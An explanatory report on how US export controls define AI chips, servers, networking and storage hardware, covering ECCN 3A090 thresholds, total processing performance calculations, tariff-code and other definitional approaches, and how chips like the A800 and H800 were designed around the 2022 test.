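# Defining chips, networking and storage hardware for export control

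## What an export control list does and where computing hardware sits on it

An export control list names the goods, software and technology that companies need a government's permission to send abroad. The main US list for civilian products, and for "dual-use" products that also have military uses, is the Commerce Control List. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most weapons are on a separate list under the State Department. Since October 2022, the Commerce Control List has had entries for the advanced chips that train and run AI systems and for computers that contain them. BIS has revised the rules around those entries several times, most recently on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS collects public comments.

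### From a shipment to a license

The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the everyday one. *Export*, the section where BIS defines the term, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, as well as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export. A reexport is the movement of an item from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within one foreign country. For AI hardware, physical movement is what matters, because BIS excludes deemed exports from the main license requirements for advanced chips.

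The regulations apply well beyond the US border. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything located in the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, foreign products that contain enough controlled American content, and some foreign products made with American technology or software. The controlled content must usually exceed 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent if the product is going to one of a few heavily restricted countries, but for certain items any amount is enough. The rule for foreign products made with American technology or software, known as the foreign direct product rule, is especially important for computing hardware because factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced accelerators. BIS (2022) added two new versions of it, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, in the same rule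 that created the chip entries.

An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license. Even a coffee mug on a shelf in Ohio is subject to the EAR. A license requirement is an additional rule that makes a particular export unlawful unless BIS has approved it or a license exception (a standing permission with conditions) covers it.

To find out whether such a requirement applies, an exporter first confirms that the item is subject to the EAR and then answers five questions from BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last question is aimed at people who finance or support weapons proliferation. The answer to the first is the item's Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, the code of its entry on the Commerce Control List. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS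 to do it, but an exporter who misclassifies an item still needs any license it requires.

Suppose a distributor in Texas wants to sell AI accelerators to a data center operator in Malaysia. The EAR apply because the accelerators are in the United States, and their ECCN is 3A090. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a license requirement for five countries, including Malaysia. The sale therefore needs a license unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the parties meet certain reporting conditions. The distributor must also check who owns the buyer, because a sale to a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever the company operates. It must check how the accelerators will be used as well, because the same rule covers data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power remotely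 to such companies.

### Reading an ECCN

BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read the code. In 3A090, the "3" is the category, electronics, one of ten that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The "A" is the product group for equipment, assemblies and components. Group B covers test and production equipment, C materials, D software and E technology, so the know-how for making a 3A090 chip appears under a different code, 3E001.

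The last three digits are less helpful. They are supposed to indicate why the government controls an item, and BIS's table assigns 000 to 099 to national security. But when BIS created 3A090, it placed the entry under "regional stability," with an additional anti-terrorism control for a few countries. Readers also can't tell from the number that the United States adopted the control alone, although such entries can be marked with a "99" right after the letter, as in 2B991. The actual reason for control is listed in the entry itself.

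An entry has a heading, a section on license requirements, a section on license exceptions and a list of the items controlled. Many headings contain the phrase "see List of Items Controlled", and where a drafter puts it changes what the entry controls. If the phrase comes at the end, the heading is only a summary and the list below it is complete. If it comes in the middle, the entry also controls whatever follows it in the heading, which is often "specially designed" parts.

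Letters after the code mark paragraphs within the entry. Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b cover two tiers of processor, which BIS separates mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory. License requirements differ by paragraph and are set out in the EAR section *Regional stability*. In the eCFR's June 2026 text of that section, high-bandwidth memory needed a license only for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a United States arms embargo, including China. The lower tier of processors needed one for a longer list of countries, and the upper tier needed one for the whole world, though by then BIS was not fully enforcing the worldwide requirement.

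For most ECCNs, an exporter checks the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An "X" in the relevant cell means the export needs a license. The regional stability controls on advanced chips instead specify their destinations in the text of the regulation, which lets BIS add conditions that would not fit in a grid, such as where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

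### The hardware of an AI data center

An AI data center is a building full of computers that work together over a fast network. Most of the arithmetic happens in accelerators, chips built to do many simple calculations in parallel. The central processor is a more general chip that runs the operating system, prepares data and sends work to the accelerators. Both need working memory, which holds the data in use and loses it when the power goes off. Central processors mostly use memory modules nearby on the board, while the leading accelerators have stacks of high-bandwidth memory inside the same package as their own processor. Drives are slower but keep their contents without power, so operators use them for training data and saved copies of a model.

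A board is a flat panel that carries chips and the connections between them. A server is a complete computer in a metal case, and a common AI server design holds eight accelerators and two central processors. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet that also supplies power and cooling. In some recent products, the whole rack is wired as one machine with dozens of accelerators. Network cards, cables and switches carry data between servers, and the switches direct the data to the right destination.

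These parts fall in three categories of the Commerce Control List, and some fall in none.

| Hardware | Usual place on the list | What the entry tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Category 3 (electronics), mainly 3A090 | The chip's processing speed, in some cases relative to its area |
| Central processor | Category 3, usually a lightly controlled entry such as 3A991 | Characteristics of the chip |
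| Working memory | Category 3: 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory, lighter entries or none for the rest | Characteristics of the memory |
| Drives | EAR99, unless an entry in Category 4 (computers) or Category 5 describes them | Often whether the drive encrypts data |
| Switches, network cards and cables | Category 5 (telecommunications and encryption), 4A994 for some high-speed interconnects, or EAR99 | Function, data rate or encryption |
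| Boards, servers and complete racks | Category 4, including 4A090 and 4A003, or Category 5 if they encrypt | A controlled chip inside, or the speed of the whole computer |

EAR99 covers any item that is subject to the EAR but does not match an entry on the control list. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a license, but the prohibitions on embargoed countries, barred buyers and forbidden uses still apply.

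No ECCN has the title "computing infrastructure hardware" or anything like it, so someone who wants to control that category has to assemble it from entries that BIS wrote at different times and for different purposes. These entries use different tests. The test in 3A090 is based on measurements of a chip, while the test in 4A090 is whether a computer contains such a chip. Entry 4A003 relies largely on adjusted peak performance, which BIS's *Definitions of Terms* bases on how fast a computer adds and multiplies numbers at least 64 bits long. That kind of arithmetic is more typical of scientific simulation than of AI. Under BIS's *Interpretations*, a part built into a machine normally takes the machine's classification, but an encryption component stays in Category 5 even inside a computer.

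BIS handles the overlap with .z paragraphs, which it adds to other ECCNs to cover products that also meet the advanced chip or computer thresholds. As a result, the June 2026 license requirement for the upper tier covered nine hardware ECCNs across the three categories, along with the matching software and technology. These entries include only the chips and the products that meet their thresholds, so an ordinary network switch or storage drive in the same building is not covered.

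### Definition, license requirement and review policy

A report that Washington has "allowed" a chip to go to China could refer to a change in any of three parts of the export regulations. The first is the item's definition in the Commerce Control List, in part 774, which determines what hardware an entry covers. The second is the license requirement, which determines which exports of that hardware need permission. For advanced chips, this is mostly in section 742.6(a), with further requirements for particular users and uses in part 744. The third is the license review policy, in section 742.6(b), which governs how officials assess applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a license unless the applicant gives it a reason to grant one. A presumption of approval makes approval the default, and case-by-case review has no default.

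The license requirement has changed several times. In 2022 BIS required a regional stability license for 3A090 chips going to China. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a framework for rationing advanced chips among countries, extended the requirement for the upper tier to the whole world. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and exporters were unsure whether an older requirement, based on where a buyer has its headquarters, had lapsed too. For more than a year, an exporter could know a chip's ECCN and still not know whether a given sale needed a license. BIS issued guidance in June 2026, and *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the older requirement had remained in force. The November rule then formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

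BIS can change how it reviews license applications without changing the definition of a controlled chip. At first it reviewed most applications to send these chips to China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 it issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its working memory. The rule amended parts 742, 744 and 748 but did not change the list in part 774. A chip under both limits was still a 3A090 chip, so its seller still needed a license but was more likely to get one.

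Those two limits are technical thresholds, but they are not in the item's definition, so a drafter who reads only the Commerce Control List will miss them. The review policy can also depend on facts unrelated to the hardware. In the June 2026 text, an application to send high-bandwidth memory to China met a presumption of approval if the recipient and its ultimate parent were both headquartered outside Macau and the Group D:5 countries, and a presumption of denial otherwise. A definition therefore does not have to include every distinction the government cares about, and some are much easier to write as conditions on the buyer.

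### What BIS wants the controls to achieve

Whether a definition catches too much or too little depends on what it is for. BIS wrote its 2022 rule to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence collection and surveillance. The uses it described were faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, calculations for designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and AI tools for monitoring citizens. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS again emphasized China's military modernization.

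The later statements are broader. In January 2025 BIS described the whole series of rules, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), as a way to keep critical technology from malicious state and non-state actors in China "and elsewhere". The November 2026 rule shifts attention from the chips as goods to the computing power they provide. BIS wants to prevent the use of foreign data centers, at a scale sufficient to train or run advanced models, for military and intelligence work that threatens the United States, and its examples now include cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and weaponized disinformation. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", to follow an executive order.)

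All of these aims concern users and uses, whereas a hardware definition can only describe physical properties. The same accelerator can help design a missile or recommend products to shoppers. Some over-inclusion (covering items the control doesn't need to restrict) and under-inclusion (missing items it does) are therefore hard to avoid. BIS acknowledged the problem of over-inclusion in November 2026, when it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, from the new requirement on remote computing. It defined the exemption by use because no property of the chip would have distinguished recommender systems from the uses of concern.

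A different measurement also suits each aim. Weapons simulation relies heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, which adjusted peak performance measures well. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, and a chip that is very fast at those can score modestly on the older measure. Training an advanced model can also take many thousands of accelerators, but an entry such as 3A090 applies to a single chip, including one bought for a university laboratory.

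## Choosing the kind of definition

A drafter can define the same piece of hardware in at least five ways: by its name and purpose, its customs code, its measured performance, its manufacturing process, or the market its seller intended it for. Exporters and customs officers both have to apply the definition, and one that works well for one group can be nearly useless to the other because they have different information. An exporter classifies the product before shipping it and can usually ask the manufacturer for documents. A customs officer must decide whether to hold the shipment using only the box, the invoice and the declared code.

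### A list of names tied to a purpose

The most obvious approach is to name the products and control them when they are for AI. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321), which U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced on January 29, 2025, takes this approach. The bill would prohibit exports of AI "technology or intellectual property" to China starting 180 days after enactment. It mentions licenses only in its clause on civil penalties.

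In export law, "technology" normally means know-how, but S. 321 extends the word to hardware. The first part of its list covers semiconductors, circuit boards, graphics processors, central processors, field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure), random access memory, hard drives and solid-state drives, along with operating systems and cloud services. The second part adds any other hardware, including networks, storage, servers and accelerators. The list also includes a "tenor processing unit", presumably an error for the tensor processing unit, Google's AI accelerator. The error would probably not matter, because the second part covers accelerators.

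These names cover nearly all the hardware in a computer shop, so only the purpose clause can really limit the definition. Under that clause, hardware counts only if someone made or supplied it "to function artificial intelligence". This seems to be a substantial restriction, since it would appear to exclude, for example, a memory module in a cash register.

The clause narrows the definition much less than it appears to, partly because the ten verbs before it include "supplied" and "deployed", so the purpose does not have to be the manufacturer's. An ordinary solid-state drive becomes AI hardware when a distributor supplies it for an AI server, while an identical drive may stay outside the definition if it goes to a different customer. To apply this test, an exporter has to know what each buyer plans to do with the drive, which a customs officer cannot learn by inspecting it.

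The larger problem is the bill's definition of AI. It takes an existing definition from a 2019 defense law and adds seven descriptions. It then adds a catch-all for anything else automated that uses computation, even in part, to reach results, help with decisions, gather data or deal with people. A cash register uses computation to collect sales data, so its memory module is AI hardware under this definition. The bill also requires that the item "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, but any working computer part would meet that requirement when AI is defined this broadly.

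A court might read the clause more narrowly. The verb "function" does not normally take an object, so a judge would have to decide what the phrase means, and could limit it to hardware built specifically to run AI. The bill would then miss a lot of the equipment it names, because many of the drives, memory modules and switches in an AI data center are general-purpose products, and their makers could truthfully say so. Depending on the reading, the clause could therefore cover far too much or far too little. Exporters would have to guess which reading applies, and would face criminal penalties for willful violations and civil penalties for the rest.

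S. 321 has simpler drafting errors too. It cites its section 3 for the definition of AI, which is in section 4. Its statement that China includes Hong Kong and Macau applies to a new chapter on research in the criminal code, and no provision extends it to the export ban.

The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee. As of July 2026, FYI's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, a tracking page from a science policy news service, showed no cosponsors and no action after introduction. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* listed no amendments. Unless Congress passes the bill, it will expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

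A more careful text has the same difficulty with names. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. It defines "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AIs, including AI chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. The definition does not mention drives, although its general wording would cover them. It would be very hard to apply as an export control because a chiller, for example, can cool a data center or a hospital and has no feature that marks it as AI equipment.

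Scher and colleagues tie the treaty's main monitoring duties to a numerical threshold rather than to that definition. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex. The monitoring duties apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because this threshold, which S. 321 lacks, determines who has to act, the broad term only has to identify the treaty's subject.

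### Customs tariff codes

Customs services in most of the world classify goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a product's code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. These codes appear on commercial invoices, packing slips and airway bills, according to *Exporting Commercial Goods*, guidance from the Export Enforcement Five (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). A customs officer can therefore apply a tariff-code definition from the paperwork, without knowing how fast a chip is or what the buyer wants it for.

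The main example comes from the sanctions on Russia. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), developed with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, contains 50 six-digit codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programs. The codes are in four tiers, and the nine in the first two include chips and radio modules of types that investigators have found in Russian missiles and drones.

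The list itself is a warning to exporters. The license requirement is in the EAR, in BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 746*, which contains the same 50 codes plus three for engines and engine parts. The requirement applies to goods sent to Russia, Belarus, Iran or the occupied Crimea region of Ukraine, and the supplement was still in force in December 2025.

| Hardware | Harmonized System code | Place on the Common High Priority List |
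|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 8542.31 | Tier 1 |
| Memory chips | 8542.32 | Tier 1 |
| Switches, routers and similar network equipment | 8517.62 | Tier 2 |
| Processing units, including many servers | 8471.50 | Tier 3.A |
| Power supplies | 8504.40 | Tier 3.A |
| Other computer units, except storage | 8471.80 | Tier 4.A |
| Hard drives | 8471.70 | None |
| Solid-state drives | 8523.51 or 8471.70 | None |

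These codes are coarse. Code 8542.31 covers both the processor in an AI accelerator and the controller in a washing machine. BIS points out that the 50 codes cover both 3A090 items and low-technology EAR99 items.

A product's code can also change with its form. An accelerator may be classified under 8542.31 as a bare chip, but on a circuit board it may fall under 8471.80 or under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, which is not on the list. BIS responded by extending Supplement No. 7 to components, parts and accessories modified or designed for a listed item, whatever their own code. (Screws and other fasteners are mostly exempt.) This closes a gap but loses some of the simplicity of tariff codes, because the officer now has to know what a part was designed for.

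Exporters can also choose the wrong code, by mistake or on purpose. BIS responded by controlling such a wide range of codes that switching to another would not help. A separate and much longer list, Supplement No. 4, held more than 2,000 codes before January 2024. According to *BIS Expands Export Control Restrictions on Russia Belarus and Iran*, a note by the law firm Wiley, it has covered all of chapters 84, 85 and 90 of the tariff since May 2023. Computers, drives and smartphones are all in chapters 84 and 85. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) then added 522 codes, which completed another 18 chapters, and gave misclassification as one of the reasons. Under the rule that created Supplement No. 4, the controls also apply whether or not the exporter knows how the buyer will use the goods.

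This breadth suited the rule's purpose, though it would be a serious flaw in most export controls. BIS wanted to weaken the industrial base that supports Russia's war and to deny the country economic resources, so it meant to restrict ordinary machinery. There was also little trade left to disrupt, at least of the kind for which companies would seek a license. BIS expected the 522 new codes to produce only five more license applications a year. It also kept a license exception for some consumer communications devices, but narrowed it in the same rule.

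None of this carries over easily to AI hardware. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Singapore, among other places, and the United States does not want to shut down the electronics trade with either country. If BIS had defined the chips by 8542.31, a company would need a license to send phone processors to an assembly plant in Malaysia.

Tariff codes are still useful for finding suspicious trade, even where they are too crude to define a controlled item. The five governments examined export data for the top two tiers and identified three worrying patterns among importers outside the sanctions coalition. Some companies had received no exports before the February 2022 invasion, some had received exports but none under these codes, and others had bought such goods before but suddenly bought far more. Investigators could search server shipments for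 similar patterns without requiring a license for every server.

### Measured performance

The main US entry for AI chips, 3A090, relies on measurement. Since BIS rewrote it in October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 or more has been enough to put a chip in the upper tier, regardless of its name or the buyer's plans. There are further tests for slower chips. Scher and colleagues give the H100 a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the threshold.

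An exporter needs reliable figures to use such a test, but most exporters cannot produce them and depend on the manufacturer. For adjusted peak performance, the older measure of computer speed, AMD (2026) publishes calculations for its EPYC server processors. Intel maintains separate documents for its processor families and updated the one for Xeon server processors in September 2026. AMD provides its figures "as is" and does not guarantee their accuracy, so the exporter bears the risk of an error.

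A customs officer cannot judge performance by looking at the hardware, because two circuit boards can look almost identical even when one is several times faster. The officer has to find a model number, trust that it is genuine and look up the specifications. This is slower than reading a tariff code, but it is possible for well-known products. It is much harder for a custom chip that a company designed for its own data centers and never advertised.

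The other weakness is that manufacturers can design around the threshold. They can make a chip that falls just below the limit, or one that scores modestly on the regulated measure but very well on something the rule leaves out. The rule may also cover a fast chip that the government had no particular wish to restrict. These problems come from how the numbers are chosen and updated, and they are usually easier to fix than a purpose clause that nobody can interpret.

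### Manufacturing process and intended market

A definition can also depend on the process used to make the chip. The draft treaty defines an "advanced computer chip" as any integrated circuit made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process. "28-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation that reached mass production around 2011, and such names no longer correspond to the size of any one feature on the chip. The foundry and the chip's designer know which process was used, but a reseller may have to look it up, and a customs officer cannot tell from the package.

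A definition based on advanced manufacturing processes is far too broad to describe AI hardware, since phones and laptops also depend on chips made with them. It works better when the government is concerned with the factory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricts manufacturing equipment to limit the production of "advanced-node integrated circuits". In that case, the process is the capability BIS wants to restrict.

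BIS also uses the process as a clue when a chip's performance is hard to establish. A BIS rule (2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule left some foundries and packaging companies with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The last kind of definition is based on what the seller designed or marketed the product to do. Entry 3A090 treats some chips differently depending on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. Marketing is easier to check than a buyer's private intentions, because an exporter can consult data sheets, product pages and sales presentations, and a customs officer can at least compare the model name with the manufacturer's website.

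However, the manufacturer writes most of that evidence. It can change a product's name, remove the word "server" from a brochure or sell nearly the same chip in two product lines. Buyers can also ignore the marketing and put gaming cards in a data center. A drafter can reduce these problems by making marketing one condition among several. For example, 3A090 still covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more even if its maker sells it only to gamers.

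### Six products under five definitions

The table below applies one text of each kind to six common products. The S. 321 column uses the bill's own definition of AI, and the tariff column uses the codes in Supplement No. 7. The performance column shows only whether TPP is at least 4,800. The process column applies the draft treaty's 28-nanometer threshold to the chips inside a finished product. The last column shows only whether a product is designed or marketed for data centers, although BIS does not use that test alone.

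| Product | S. 321 | Tariff codes | Performance | Process | Design or marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center accelerator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming card | Yes | Yes | Only the fastest | Yes | No |
| Server central processor | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Ethernet switch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if its main chip is recent | Only data center models |
| Solid-state drive | Yes | Not under its own code | No | Usually, because of its controller chip | Only data center models |
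| Smartphone | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

S. 321 covers all six products, and the process test covers nearly all of them. Neither can separate an accelerator from a smartphone. The tariff codes cover gaming cards but not smartphones, because the governments chose the codes based on what Russia needs to build weapons. The longer Russia list would cover every product in the table if BIS used it instead.

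The marketing test removes the consumer products but keeps ordinary server equipment. Only the performance test comes close to isolating the accelerator, which is a good reason to base the chip entry on that test. It is less informative about switches and drives, because TPP measures arithmetic and these products matter to AI for moving and storing data. A government that wants to control them needs a different measurement, such as a data rate.

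A drafter can also combine the methods. The 25 percent import tariff that President Trump imposed on certain AI chips in January 2026 uses a two-step definition. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, a product must first fall under tariff code 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and then meet the performance specifications in an annex. Customs officers can use the declared code to rule out most shipments and ask for technical data only on the rest.

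The specifications are very narrow. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers a product only if it contains a logic chip in one of two ranges. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with total DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The government's fact sheet described the tariff as applying to two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, so the annex is close to a list of specific products identified by their specifications. The H100 is nearly as fast as the H200 at arithmetic, but its slower memory puts it outside the first range. A bare chip under 8542.31 would also fall outside the tariff, whatever its performance.

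Narrow ranges are reasonable for a tax on two known products but would be dangerous in an export control. A manufacturer could raise a chip's TPP from 21,000 to 21,200, which would move it out of the second range and free it from the restriction on the slower version. Entry 3A090.a avoids this by setting a minimum TPP and no maximum.

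## Setting the threshold for processors

The performance thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b date from October 2023. BIS restated the whole entry with the same figures in February 2025, when it corrected the license requirements. No rule issued in 2026 appears to have changed them. The January rule did not amend the Commerce Control List, and in April BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only some dates in a note for foundries. The November rule amends the list, but neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's account mentions a new threshold for processors.

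The thresholds use two measures, TPP and performance density. BIS has since used TPP in other rules, including the ceiling of 21,000 in its review policy for China and a new limit of 12 million on the computing power that a data center can supply to Chinese companies before its hardware needs a license. An exporter who miscalculates TPP can therefore misapply these rules as well as misclassify the processor.

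### Calculating total processing performance

The formula in the entry is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which BIS writes as D = A × B + C. Training or running an AI model consists largely of these computations. The formula begins with a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speed on a data sheet normally includes this doubling, so an exporter who starts from that figure only has to multiply it by the bit length.

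The next step is to check that the data sheet figure is for dense operations, meaning that the chip does every multiplication. Many accelerators can skip some multiplications by zero when data is "sparse", and manufacturers like to advertise the higher speed this allows. Nvidia's headline figure for 16-bit operations on the H100 is 1,979 trillion per second with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, about 989 trillion. BIS counts only dense performance for chips that can do both, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The headline figure would give 31,664.

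The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits, the operation counts as 8-bit. If it multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one, the operation counts as 16-bit, so a manufacturer can't lower the counted bit length by shortening only one of the inputs.

Most accelerators work with several bit lengths, and the exporter has to calculate a TPP for each and use the highest. For the H100, 8-bit and 16-bit operations give the same TPP, apart from rounding, because the chip does twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra can do about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations, which gives 60,000, so the exporter has to use 60,000. A scientific chip can also qualify on 64-bit operations alone, since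 75 trillion per second are enough for a TPP of 4,800.

Finally, the exporter adds up the TPPs of all the processing units on the chip. BIS does not define a processing unit, so it is unclear which circuits to count. An Nvidia accelerator has specialized circuits for matrix arithmetic, called tensor cores, alongside more general ones. The usual figure for the H100 counts only the tensor cores. Adding the general circuits could change the classification of a chip that is close to a threshold.

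BIS wants the theoretical maximum speed, and assumes that this is the highest speed the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" ("annual" is presumably meant to be "manual"). This lets an exporter do the calculation without testing a chip. Printing a lower speed would not let a manufacturer escape the control, because the theoretical maximum would still be higher. For the same reason, relying on a software speed limit that a later update could remove would be risky.

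The formula replaced one that exporters had found hard to use. The October 2022 version multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second, but it did not define an operation. One commenter said the industry had no consistent definition either, and another worried that the wording could cover any kind of data processing. BIS (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and developed the present one with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which draws on industry expertise. Counting only multiply-accumulate computations also keeps the measure focused on AI, since a chip's speed at other tasks, such as sorting records, does not count.

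BIS gave the makers of programmable chips less help. One commenter argued that such a chip has no inherent speed because it depends on the circuits the buyer sets up, and suggested a practical manual. BIS considered a guide but decided that simpler wording was better. The revised entry explicitly covers field-programmable devices but gives no separate method for rating them. An exporter would presumably have to estimate the speed of the fastest multiply-accumulate design that could fit on the chip.

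### Performance density and the area that counts

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one package can contain several. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and a main die of about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The area includes only logic dies, not ordinary memory, and only those made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat, and most foundries adopted them at around the 16-nanometer generation. If dies with flat transistors counted, a manufacturer could attach a large, cheap piece of older silicon to a fast processor and report a much lower density.

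Dies with non-planar transistors count toward the applicable area even if they do little or no AI arithmetic. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 20,912. Its eight compute dies, of roughly 115 square millimeters each, are stacked on four dies of roughly 370 square millimeters each that mostly handle memory and data transfer. Counting only the compute dies would give a density of nearly 23. But the other four also have non-planar transistors, so the applicable area is about 2,400 square millimeters and the density is 8.7.

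This makes no difference to the MI325X, which is far above 4,800 TPP. Extra area could keep a slower chip below a threshold. It would be expensive, because advanced silicon costs a lot and larger dies are more likely to have defects, but a designer could at least fill the space with something useful, such as fast on-chip memory.

The definition also has a small gap: a chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable die area, so calculating its density would require dividing by zero. The sensible reading is that the density tests do not apply to such a chip. Few planar chips are likely to reach 1,600 TPP, the lowest figure at which density matters.

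### The thresholds

A chip is in 3A090.a if it meets either of two tests, and in 3A090.b if it meets either of two others.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

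Below 4,800 TPP, the tests apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. When BIS created the lower tier, it also created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets exporters notify the agency of some shipments instead of applying for a license.

The fourth test, b.2, has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip of 5,000 TPP with a density of 4 fits both a.1 and b.2. An exporter should treat it as a 3A090.a chip, because nothing in b.2 removes it from the upper tier. An upper limit like the one in b.1 would have prevented this overlap.

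A chip of exactly 4,800 TPP has a density of 5.92 if its die measures about 811 square millimeters. That is close to the largest die that standard chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters. The a.2 test therefore covers smaller chips with at least as much performance per square millimeter as a very large chip at the main threshold.

Under the lower tier, the practical ceiling for an uncontrolled data center chip is just under 2,400 TPP. A chip slightly below that level needs more than about 750 square millimeters of applicable area to keep its density below 3.2, which is possible with one very large die. At 2,400 TPP, the required area doubles to more than 1,500 square millimeters, because the b.1 test starts at a density of 1.6. Even with two dies of the maximum size, a manufacturer could reach only about 2,740 TPP before b.1 applied, using twice the silicon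 for about 14 percent more speed.

Chips outside 3A090 usually still fall under another entry. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a much lower threshold, 8 trillion operations per second, for 3A991.p. BIS controls that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, a control that does not require a license for most destinations, including China.

### The October 2022 test and the chips made to avoid it

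The first version of 3A090 covered chips that met two thresholds. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but excluding connections to working memory.

Testing both a chip's processing speed and the speed of its connections made technical sense. Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange intermediate results constantly, so a fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting for data. Testing connections also helped to separate chips meant for large clusters from those mostly used alone.

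The figures closely match one product, Nvidia's A100, the company's main data center accelerator before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 4,992 TPP, which is 4 percent above the threshold. Its links to other accelerators run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to bring its chips below only one of the thresholds. Within weeks of the rule, it announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same 16-bit speed as the H100 but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia could export both to China without a license under 3A090.

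| Chip | TPP | Links to other accelerators (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

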